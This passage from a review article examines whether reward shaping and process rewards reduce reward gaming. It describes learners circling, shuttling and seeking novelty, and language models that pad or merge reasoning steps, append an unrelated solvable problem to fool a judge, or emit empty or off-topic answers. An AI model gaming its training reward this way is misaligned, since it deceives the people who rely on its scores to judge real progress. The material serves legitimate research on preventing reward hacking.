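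The learner's preference for honest work doesn't last. If it acts at random 5% of the time, it tries cheating in about 2.5% of episodes. Each try closes a tenth of the gap between the estimated value of cheating and 1. The estimate passes 0.81, the value of honest work, on the sixteenth try, which comes after about 640 episodes on average, and from then on the learner cheats. After 300 episodes, the learner would be cheating in roughly half of many runs with the bonus and in at least seven in eight without it. After a few thousand episodes, it would be cheating in practically all of them.

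If a rarer exploit required four unusual choices in a row, each with a 2.5% chance, the learner would stumble on it about once in 2.6 million episodes, and the head start could last for all of training. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the most protection against exploits that are hard to find by accident, as long as the learner doesn't explore more efficiently than the one in this example.

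Bahrpeyma describes how Laud and DeJong explain the speed-up more generally, by counting the decisions between an action and the first informative reward. When that count is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task, which may be much smaller than the whole. In the example, the bonus cuts the count for honest work from three decisions to one, which was already the count for cheating.

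A poor potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal for the first time. Such a learner would rarely game its reward, but only because it would rarely do anything that earns reward.

### Guidance that points at the exploit

If learning speed were the designer's only concern, a natural choice of potential would be the highest return achievable from each state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, with this potential, the reward plus the bonus is zero for every best action and negative for every other, so the learner can recognise a good action in one step.

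With a flawed proxy, however, the highest-scoring action may be an exploit. In the cheat-or-work example, the highest achievable proxy return is 1 at the start and 0.9 after one honest step. With shaping, cheating immediately earns 1 − 1 = 0, while the first honest step earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The shaping bonus therefore guides the learner toward cheating, even though it doesn't change how the policies rank.

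Some methods derive the potential from the learner's own value estimates instead of having the designer write it by hand. Bahrpeyma recommends these methods as a starting point when the designer has no special knowledge of the task. This is sensible when the designer trusts the reward, but if the reward has a loophole, the estimates come to reflect it during training, and a potential built from them will probably speed up gaming. To favour honest behaviour, the potential has to contain information that the proxy reward lacks, such as which intermediate steps belong to an honest solution.

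### What happens when an episode ends

The proof above assumed that the run never ends, but most training uses episodes that do. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that ending an episode can break the guarantee. If an episode ends after N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the final state s_N depends on what the learner did.

In his example, a learner starts in a state with a potential of zero and chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the learner should prefer the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

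The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if the episode only ran out of time. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. An earlier proposal was to give no bonus on the final move, but Grześ found that this only shifts the problem to the state before. The final potential must be zero even when γ is 1. When a program learns the potential from data, the designer has to set the final value to zero, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

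In the cheat-or-work example, this rule causes the penalty of 0.8 on the last honest step. If a designer broke the rule by giving the honest ending a potential of 1 and the cheating ending 0, honest work would gain 0.729 and score 1.539, compared with 1 for cheating. But that would amount to a bonus for finishing honestly, which requires some way to tell honest endings from dishonest ones. If the potential only measured how finished the work looks, both endings might get 1. Cheating would then earn 1.9, and its lead over honest work would grow from 0.19 to about 0.36.

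### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want guidance to change as the learner improves. Some researchers had assumed that the potential must settle before the learner can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it needn't, provided that each state's potential is the one in force when the learner arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

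where t and t′ are the arrival times in the two states. The amount the learner receives for arriving in a state is then still the amount it pays on leaving, and everything in between cancels as before. They illustrated the result with random potentials that never settled. They also proved that changing potentials are no longer equivalent to a set of initial estimates, since no starting table can contain later changes. A changing potential can therefore keep influencing what the learner explores long after training has begun.

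Switching the bonus off mid-episode can change which policy scores best. Suppose the designer of the cheat-or-work example switches it off after the second honest step. The learner has already collected 0.45 + 0.198 = 0.648, and the third step's penalty, also worth 0.648 after discounting, is never applied. Honest work now totals 1.458 and scores higher than cheating, but a learner that gives up after two steps also keeps the 0.648. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the penalty of 0.8 still applies on the last step, and the total for honest work returns to 0.81. Switching the bonus off between episodes avoids this problem because each episode's terms cancel separately.

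Bahrpeyma reads the guarantee more narrowly than Devlin and Kudenko do. In this reading, it covers a potential that changes on a timetable, as long as time counts as part of the state. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies only to a much larger process that includes the learner, and it may not hold for the original task. The bonuses still cancel along any single run, so this dependence doesn't by itself make such methods exploitable, but the usual results about learners finding the best policy no longer apply automatically.

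The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged fails for one published method, dynamic potential-based advice. The method was meant to let people give any advice they liked, such as a reward of 1 for moving right or down on a grid, while a program learned a matching potential. Because this potential scores actions as well as states, the bonus lowers the values of different actions by different amounts, and a learner that picks the action with the highest value may pick the wrong one. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed in theory and in experiments that starting the potential at zero doesn't prevent this, although the method's inventors believed it would.

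The original experiments used only good advice, so they could not reveal the fault. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They had more success with a method that biases the choice of actions towards the advice, without changing the reward, and gradually reduces that bias to zero. This method learned the best policy even when the advice was misleading.

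Other researchers have corrected novelty bonuses, which are not naturally potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes one correction by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts the whole bonus by the end of the episode. Another uses the learner's estimates to adjust each bonus so that actions that are worse under the original reward remain worse. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the second kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than training without the bonuses. The second correction's guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies. Both corrections preserve the best policies under the original reward, so neither would remove an exploit that scores best.

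### What the theorem leaves open for real training runs

The theorem compares the returns of complete policies, but it doesn't specify which policy a learner will have reached when the computing budget runs out. For neural networks, this can depend on details that have no effect in the theorem.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. Every constant gives the same ranking of policies, but the choice can affect learning. When a learner first tries an action, its estimate for that action rises only if the reward plus the bonus exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial estimate. If all estimates in the cheat-or-work example began at 5, the threshold would be 0.5, so the first honest step, which yields 0.45, would lower the estimate for honest work. Adding a suitable constant to the potentials prevents this.

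The first test used Q-learning on a square grid, where the learner had to reach the opposite corner. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it contained everything needed to solve the task. The task gave a reward only at the goal, and the initial estimates were −1, 0 or 1. For each initial estimate, only one of the constants tried led to the best route within 250,000 training steps. With the others, performance didn't improve at all.

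When each step instead carried a penalty of 1, some runs converged very quickly and others never did, even with the recommended constant. The constant had lowered every potential by about 20, so a learner received a one-off bonus of about 20 whenever an episode ended, even if it had only run out of time. Some learners kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. The potentials met Grześ's condition, and with unlimited training these learners would have found the goal, but in the training they had, they pursued the bonus instead.

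The pattern also appeared with neural networks. In Cart Pole, a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright, and the potential rewarded a small pole angle. Learners improved faster with shaping than without it when the constant was zero or raised the potentials, but their performance stayed close to zero when the constant lowered the potentials. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the potential rewarded speed. Only two of the constants produced policies that reliably solved the task. These results are averages over ten training runs per setting.

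None of these tasks contained a deliberate exploit, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about gaming. They do show that a potential-based term can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. A badly scaled potential could therefore appear to prevent gaming because the agent has learned very little, which is another reason to compare runs at equal proxy reward.

Another weakness of smoothly varying potentials is that a small step forward can receive a negative bonus, because discounting outweighs the gain in potential. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.5, any improvement smaller than about 0.056 makes the bonus negative. If the intended solution consists of many small steps, the bonus may discourage it in the short run. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that smaller steps still receive a positive bonus.

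Many systems also store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. If the potential has changed since the experience was stored, the stored bonuses are out of date. According to Bahrpeyma, recalculating only the potential of the arrival state breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both potentials preserves the cancellation, but the learner faces a slightly different task after every change. Keeping the old bonuses preserves the original record but mixes bonuses from many versions of the potential in one training batch. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works best.

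This uncertainty affects current systems. Bahrpeyma discusses one that derives its potential from the judgements of a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The system retrains the potential periodically and recalculates the stored bonuses. Its designers claim that the guarantee still holds, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this from their description.

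## When does the learner game the guidance itself?

A potential-based bonus can't change which policy scores best, but many hand-written bonuses aren't potential-based. These can create exploits even when the original reward measures exactly what the designer wants.

### A bonus for going back and forth

Suppose a robot stands three steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To help the robot, the designer adds a bonus of 0.4 for each step towards the goal. Steps away from the goal carry no penalty.

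A robot that walks straight to the goal collects 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 in bonuses and 0.81 for the goal, which makes 1.89. A robot that steps forward and back forever collects 0.4 on every second step:

0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.9⁴ + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.11

Shuttling earns more, so a robot that maximises its return never reaches the goal. It earns even more, 2.29, by first taking two steps forward and then shuttling beside the goal.

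A smaller bonus would help, but it is safe only below about 0.27. A bonus of 0.3 is still too large, which is easy to miss because shuttling at the start earns 1.58, less than the 1.62 from going to the goal. Shuttling beside the goal, however, earns 1.72. At γ = 0.99 the limit drops to about 0.02, because the robot gives more weight to the bonuses it can collect later.

A potential-based term removes the gain, whatever its size. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 one step closer, 1 beside the goal, and 0 at the goal itself, where the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step forward earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The step back loses 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing.

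| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.4 per step forward | With the potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | 1.89 | 0.81 |
| Shuttle at the start | 0 | 2.11 | 0 |
| Shuttle beside the goal | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |

A designer might subtract 0.4 for each step away. Each round trip from the start would still gain 0.04, because the penalty comes later than the bonus. That gain is harmless in this task, since repeating the trip would add only 0.21 in total.

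### From a bicycle to self-driving cars

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set their program the tasks of keeping a bicycle upright and riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner would hardly ever reach the goal by chance, which made a bonus for progress attractive. The program then rode in circles, which Bahrpeyma calls the canonical example of badly designed guidance. Circling is much like shuttling, because about half of each lap leads towards a distant goal and half leads away from it. A bonus for approaching therefore grows with every lap unless a penalty for moving away cancels it. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved both problems.

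The boat in CoastRunners also went in circles, but a potential-based term would not have fixed that, because the points it collected were the game's own score. Researchers at OpenAI had assumed that this score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. They suggested demonstrations or a small amount of human feedback as remedies.

Engineers often don't record which part of a reward is the goal and which part is guidance. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for steering straight, and one penalised it for changing lanes. That penalty would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

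Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail. None separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Only one discussed a harmful effect. Its simulated racing cars missed the best line because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track. Most of the eight also didn't report their learners' return, so when a car crashed often, a reader couldn't tell whether it had learned badly or had learned what the reward encouraged.

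Knox and colleagues could test only the combined reward because the papers they reviewed had merged guidance and goal. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. A bonus for progress makes this mistake more likely because the car collects it before crashing, but so does too small a crash penalty. We therefore can't tell how much of the problem came from shaping.

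The audit found no blatant loopholes like the circling bicycle. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had removed them, since all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the learned driving looked satisfactory. They also suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward. Exploits that didn't appear in the test runs could appear in a longer run, so the lack of loopholes in published work is weak evidence that hand-written bonuses are safe.

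They recommend defining the two parts separately and reporting the return with and without shaping. To check for a loophole, they suggest taking a run that contains undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the worse run scores higher, there is probably a loophole. The test is easy to run, but it covers only the behaviours that somebody thinks to compare. With a bonus of 0.3, testing the robot's shuttling at the start would reveal no loophole, but testing its shuttling beside the goal would reveal one.

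### A speed bonus for a security agent

Guidance can also do harm that is less visible than a loop. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on a standard security-testing exercise, in which an agent has to gain administrator rights on a deliberately vulnerable computer. Each round consists of one reply from the model and the commands in it. A program checks whether the agent has succeeded.

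Normann and colleagues used a basic reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. They also tried two bonuses, separately and together. One added up to 1 for succeeding in few rounds, and the other added up to 0.1 for succeeding with little computing time. Failed attempts earned no bonus, so every success scored higher than every failure. The team left out rewards for intermediate steps because it had no reliable way to check progress.

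They trained the same starting model with each reward for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on tasks not seen in training. The table shows the success rates, with 100 attempts per test.

| Reward | Within 5 rounds, selected checkpoint | Within 20 rounds, selected checkpoint | Within 20 rounds, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
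| With cost bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus initially produced quick successes, as intended. By step 1,000, however, the agent trained with it solved 8 percentage points fewer tasks than the agent with the basic reward. Adding the round bonus to the cost bonus also lowered success by 8 points. Normann and colleagues think the agents had learned a shortcut for reducing the number of rounds. In the first round, the agents often tried familiar solutions before seeing any evidence that these would apply. This kept working on the training tasks but transferred poorly to new ones.

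Held-out success fell under all four rewards while success in training stayed high, which Normann and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the training tasks. The round bonus therefore explains at most the extra 8 points. With 100 attempts per test, a gap of that size could also be chance, though this is less likely because it appeared in both comparisons. The four selected checkpoints were within three points of each other, so stopping early would have avoided nearly all of the harm.

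Even if every success earns a higher reward than every failure, training can still lower the success rate. Suppose that, with a limit of 20 rounds, a hasty agent succeeds 75% of the time and needs two rounds, while a careful agent succeeds 85% of the time and needs ten. A failure earns −1, and a success earns 1 plus a round bonus, which is 0.9 for the hasty agent and 0.5 for the careful one. The hasty agent then averages 0.75 × 1.9 − 0.25 = 1.18 and the careful agent 0.85 × 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.13, so training would favour the hasty agent.

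If the bonus were a tenth as large, the careful agent would win 0.74 to 0.57. In the experiment, the cost bonus had a tenth of the round bonus's weight, and Normann and colleagues didn't try other weights, so the cost bonus's better result may have come from its small size as much as from what it measured.

### Taking exploration bonuses back

Exploration bonuses reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar situations. They help in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a learner without them rarely scores, but learners also game them. In the "noisy TV problem", a learner keeps returning to a source of random events, such as a screen full of static, because the events never become familiar. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, note a version of this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where learners with such a bonus tend to seek out danger,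 a behaviour researchers call "dancing with skulls".

These bonuses are hard to write as a potential for each state, because they depend on everything the learner has seen before. The correction that takes back the whole bonus by the end of an episode is called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), and it makes the entire deduction on the last step. As the last step is heavily discounted, the deduction has to be larger than the original bonuses. For a bonus of 1 on the first step of an episode with N steps, it is

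1 / γᴺ⁻¹

In a ten-step episode with γ = 0.9, this comes to about 2.6. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000.

PBIM sped up training in small grid tasks, but when Forbes and colleagues tried it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long, the learner never scored a point. They traced the failure to the enormous deduction at the end of the episode, which prevented further learning. They ran each of two versions of PBIM only once, but judging by the arithmetic, more runs probably would not have helped.

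Generalized reward matching (GRM) deducts each bonus after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. If F(t) is the original bonus at step t, then after the first D steps and before the last one the learner receives

F(t) − F(t − D) / γᴰ

A short delay keeps the deductions small but also leaves little of the guidance, and with no delay the bonus disappears. The best setting in the trials was D = 1, which deducts each bonus on the next step. Over ten runs for each of two versions, GRM scored significantly lower than the uncorrected exploration bonus. In this game, learners did better with a bonus that could mislead them than with either of the provably safe conversions.

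### Correcting a bonus only where it misleads

PBIM and GRM make the total bonus the same whatever the learner does. Forbes and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary, since a bonus may favour some actions over others as long as the best actions under the original reward remain the best. Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only where the bonus would stop those actions from being the best.

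To do this, the learner estimates future original reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the learner's usual behaviour under the original reward, but the bonuses would make it as good or better, ADOPS lowers its bonus until the action is slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good under the original reward, but the bonuses make it look worse, ADOPS raises its bonus until it no longer looks worse.

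Suppose the shuttling robot, with its bonus of 0.4, currently heads for the goal and is one step away. Entering the goal earns 1 plus the 0.4 bonus, for a total of 1.4. Stepping away and then coming back earns 0.81 from the original reward and 0.684 in bonuses, for a total of 1.494, which is 0.094 more. ADOPS deducts slightly more than 0.094 from the step away and leaves the full bonus on steps towards the goal.

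The correction is weaker if the robot has already settled into shuttling. Shuttling earns no original reward, and ADOPS raises the bonus for entering the goal only until it ties with stepping away. Forbes and colleagues assume that training won't settle on such a policy. If the robot enters the goal even occasionally, its estimates will show that stepping away is worse, and ADOPS will start to penalise stepping away. The assumption seems reasonable when the goal is one step away, but less convincing when the learner has never reached the goal, because its estimates then contain no information about it.

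In *Montezuma's Revenge*, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average over 20 runs each than the ordinary exploration bonus, but only one was significantly better (p = 0.038). That version introduced the correction gradually, because the learner's estimates are poor at the start of training. A variant that also halved the exploration bonus learned faster than the others, which suggests that the usual bonus was too large. The experiment measured game scores, not how often learners gamed the bonus, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from less gaming.

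### Learning how much weight a bonus deserves

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, point out another weakness of potential-based shaping. It gives no systematic head start to the many learners that use policy-gradient methods. These learners have no table of estimates for a bonus to improve, and instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when a high return followed it. A potential-based term lowers the return after every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Gupta and colleagues proved that it therefore leaves the average adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier.

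Their alternative, BARFI, learns how far to trust a bonus. In the main experiments, the learner trains on a mixture:

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × original reward + φ₃(s) × bonus

The first term is a learned extra reward, and the other two terms have weights that can vary by state. An inner loop trains a policy on the mixture. An outer loop measures how much original reward this policy earns, estimates how a small change in each weight would affect that amount, and adjusts the weights. The inner loop then continues from its latest policy. The outer loop also favours mixtures that work with a small discount factor, since these show quickly whether an action was good.

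Gupta and colleagues used a small grid where reaching the goal earned a reward of 100 and entering the central cell earned a bonus of 50. The bonus was supposed to mark progress, but a learner can collect it repeatedly by circling the centre. Their method, BARFI, learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty.

On two standard control tasks, they also compared BARFI with simply adding the bonus and with a potential-based version. In Cart Pole, the helpful bonus rewarded the actions of a good policy and the misleading one rewarded those of a bad policy. In Mountain Car, one bonus rewarded following an effective strategy, while the other rewarded speed, which is only partly useful. Scores near 500 in Cart Pole and near 1 in Mountain Car are close to the best possible.

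| Method | Cart Pole, helpful bonus | Cart Pole, misleading bonus | Mountain Car, helpful bonus | Mountain Car, speed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus simply added | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based version | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that worked in all four cases, and it lost little performance when the bonus was good. The potential-based results look odd because three of the four bonuses depend on the action, which the original theorem doesn't cover. If two good actions in a row each have a potential of 1 and γ is 0.9, the first earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so a good action is penalized. The table is therefore not a fair test of ordinary potential-based shaping. Only the speed bonus depends on the state alone, and its failure fits Müller and Kudenko's finding that most potentials of this kind didn't reliably solve the same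 task.

BARFI uses the original reward to evaluate every bonus, which creates a problem when the loophole is in that reward. In Osei's grid, hiding dirt under rugs earned slightly more proxy reward than delivering it to the bin. A penalty for dropping rugs counts as bad guidance by that measure, so BARFI would tend to reduce its weight. PBIM would cancel the penalty at the end of the episode. A designer who adds a penalty to stop an exploit in the original reward therefore shouldn't apply BARFI or PBIM to that penalty.

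## Does rewarding intermediate reasoning steps reduce gaming?

Process rewards may reduce gaming because they can withhold credit from a correct answer that a model reached by bad reasoning. This argument is good when the step scores are accurate, but language models have also learned to game the step scores during training, sometimes within a few dozen updates.

### How often does a right answer hide bad reasoning?

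Step scores can withhold reward for bad reasoning only if the outcome reward would have rewarded it, and how often that happens depends on the task. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared maths problems with a judging task, in which a model criticises two replies and then names the better one. In maths, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number. In the judging task, a model that guesses is right about half the time. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from one seven-billion-parameter judge.

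These figures depend on what counts as flawed. Wang and colleagues asked a language model whether a critique made the same main points as a human critic, so a valid point that the human had missed could count against the critique. The best version of this check agreed with the labels on about 92% of 49 hand-labelled examples.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter judge with this reward:

- −1 for an invalid format
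- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus if the critique was sound

A second model predicted the bonus for examples without a human critique. Only correct verdicts could earn the bonus, so a good-looking critique could not make up for a wrong choice. The trained judge averaged 63.4% over seven test sets, versus 61.6% for a judge trained without the bonus. (The published table gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) When wrong verdicts could also earn the bonus, the average was 62.8%. The gain is modest, but it came in a task where bad reasoning often earns the outcome reward.

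### Selecting answers is easier than training on step scores

Early studies used process rewards both to train models and to choose among their sampled answers, and the results of the two uses are easy to mix up. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process feedback on grade-school maths problems. Training on outcomes alone gave about the same share of right answers and needed fewer human labels, but getting the reasoning right required process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Among right answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4% with their best methods. However, those methods combined training with using a reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers.

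In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, covering some 12,000 problems. They used it to select among solutions written by a language model, which produced up to 1,860 for each competition problem. The process reward model selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model. The researchers did not train the language model to raise the step scores.

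Selecting the best of several answers is a mild test of a process reward model. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, picking the best of 1,860 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 6.5 nats from the original model. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, towards kinds of text that were not in the reward model's training data. Good performance at selecting answers is therefore weak evidence that a process reward model will be safe to train on.

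The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar view. Its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, as *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also mentions. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking answers, but objected to using them for training because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and check, and because a learned scorer leads to reward hacking. The report gave no measurements to support these objections, so they are best read as one team's experience.

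Reasoning steps can also be scored without a learned scorer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths and checked its steps against the calculations in a reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning, 45 questions | Average difference in length from the reference, in steps |
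|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

The process reward clearly helped this small model find right answers. The paper's abstract also says that process-only training improved the reasoning, but the paper's measurements show the opposite. The process-only model wrote the longest solutions and sometimes repeated steps, which looks like mild gaming of the step score despite the length penalty. The evidence for this is thin, since 22% of 45 questions is only ten. A mixture with 10% process reward scored 49.3%, worse than the outcome reward alone, which suggests either conflicting incentives or large chance variation between runs.

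### Padding, merging and changing the subject

The exploits are more blatant with learned scorers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to comment on each step of a maths solution, mark the step correct or incorrect, and then give a verdict on the whole solution. They used the judge to train a seven-billion-parameter model, trying several reward formulas.

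One reward formula gave 60% of the weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. The model learned to split simple operations into many steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, when it spelled out basic additions as several calculations. Adding easy steps raises the share of correct steps without fixing any mistakes. If two steps are wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises that share from 89% to 95%.

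Another formula divided each step's score by the number of steps. The model then did the reverse and packed its whole solution into a single step. One step marked correct earned the full score, whereas each step of a longer solution earned only a fraction.

The most damaging exploit appeared when the judge checked the steps but only its final verdict counted toward the reward. After attempting the assigned problem, the model added an unrelated one that it could solve, and the judge graded the added problem. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues also trained with a judge that gave a final verdict without checking the steps. That run collapsed too, but later, at about update 400. Checking the steps therefore gave no protection against this exploit.

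A format rule stopped the gaming by giving a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one final answer with no text after it. With this rule, training on the verdict of the judge that explained its step marks gave an average of 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for training on known right answers. The advantage also held on all six tests when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem, so it was probably not just lucky sampling. Perhaps the judge withheld reward from right answers with bad reasoning, as the argument for process rewards predicts, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The successful reward was a single number for the whole solution, so it was in effect an outcome reward from a judge that had read the steps.

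Using the step marks directly did produce a higher score. One variant reinforced correct steps in above-average solutions, discouraged incorrect steps in below-average ones, and ignored all other steps. It scored 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% using the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this variant also produced increasingly long solutions, in which the judge missed most of the errors.

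Rewards for written criticism have the same weakness. In an early version of their bonus, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for covering the human critic's points and didn't penalise extra ones, so the judge produced too many criticisms. They then penalised extra points, but after long training the judge began to repeat identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, they told the scorer to look for repetition first. They gave no figures for how common either behaviour was.

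### Adding scores, averaging them or taking the lowest

Several of these exploits depend on how the designer combines the step scores. A model trained on their sum can gain by padding its solution, because ten steps scored 0.9 add up to 9, while five add up to 4.5. A sum also lets good steps make up for bad ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces this weakness to the standard way of adding up future rewards.

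In the invented example below, a sound step scores 0.9 and a wrong step scores 0.2. For the last column, a model estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. The estimate starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 for the sound solution and at 0.2 for the others.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest score | Change in estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
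| Five steps, one of them wrong | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| The same, plus five trivial steps | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded wrong solution the highest total. Averaging them puts the sound solution first but still rewards padding, as the runs with the step-checking judge showed. Padding doesn't affect the lowest step score or the change in estimated success.

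In Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score as its return, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, they weight the scores so that the lowest one dominates, which lets them leave the rest of the training program unchanged. They trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels and used it to train a seven-billion-parameter maths model on about 8,000 problems.

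When the scores for the reasoning steps were added together as usual, training collapsed at update 25. The process reward model gave high scores to remarks about how to approach a problem, so the language model learned to write those remarks without solving the problems. By update 80, its average on five tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When the lowest step score was used instead, the best saved version reached 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from training on verified answers alone. Using the lowest score did more than delay gaming, because the model improved a great deal before any gaming appeared.

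But gaming appeared at about update 270. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer maths problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used the process reward alone, and they consider it inevitable with current process reward models.

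When they added verified answers for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of this mixture's lead over the process reward alone and the verified reward alone came from a single test with 40 problems. On the other four tests, all three averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixture also scored highest with two other starting models, by two to three percentage points. The stability of the training curves is better evidence about gaming than these accuracy scores are.

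Verifying answers didn't prevent gaming in every run. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward in another run, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried withholding the reward from answers that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

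### Rewarding progress towards a right answer

The method in the last column of the table rewards each step for how much it changes the estimated chance of success. This is potential-based shaping with the estimate as the potential and γ = 1, so the rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first. The first estimate depends only on the question, so the model can increase its total reward only by raising the last one. Splitting or merging steps doesn't change the total unless it changes the last estimate.

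The last estimate can still be wrong. Suppose a model finishes a failed solution with an estimate of 0.2, then adds an unrelated problem that it can solve, and the estimate rises to 0.95. The model receives the increase of 0.75 however the designer divides it among the steps. If a verifier supplies the outcome reward, the designer can prevent this by setting the last estimate to zero, as Grześ's rule for the end of an episode requires. The step rewards together then add only a constant to the verifier's reward. Without a verifier, the last estimate is the outcome reward, and a model can exploit any error in it.

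Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, developed a version of this called conditional reward modeling, or CRM. Their reward model estimates h(t), the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step t, given that every earlier step was right. The reward for the step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

If each of two steps has a 10% chance of going wrong, the estimated chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two rewards add up to log 0.81, or about −0.21. No reward can be above zero, so an extra step never raises the total.

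Zhang and colleagues cite the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies, but without a verifier, this guarantee applies only to the policies that score best on the reward model's final estimate.

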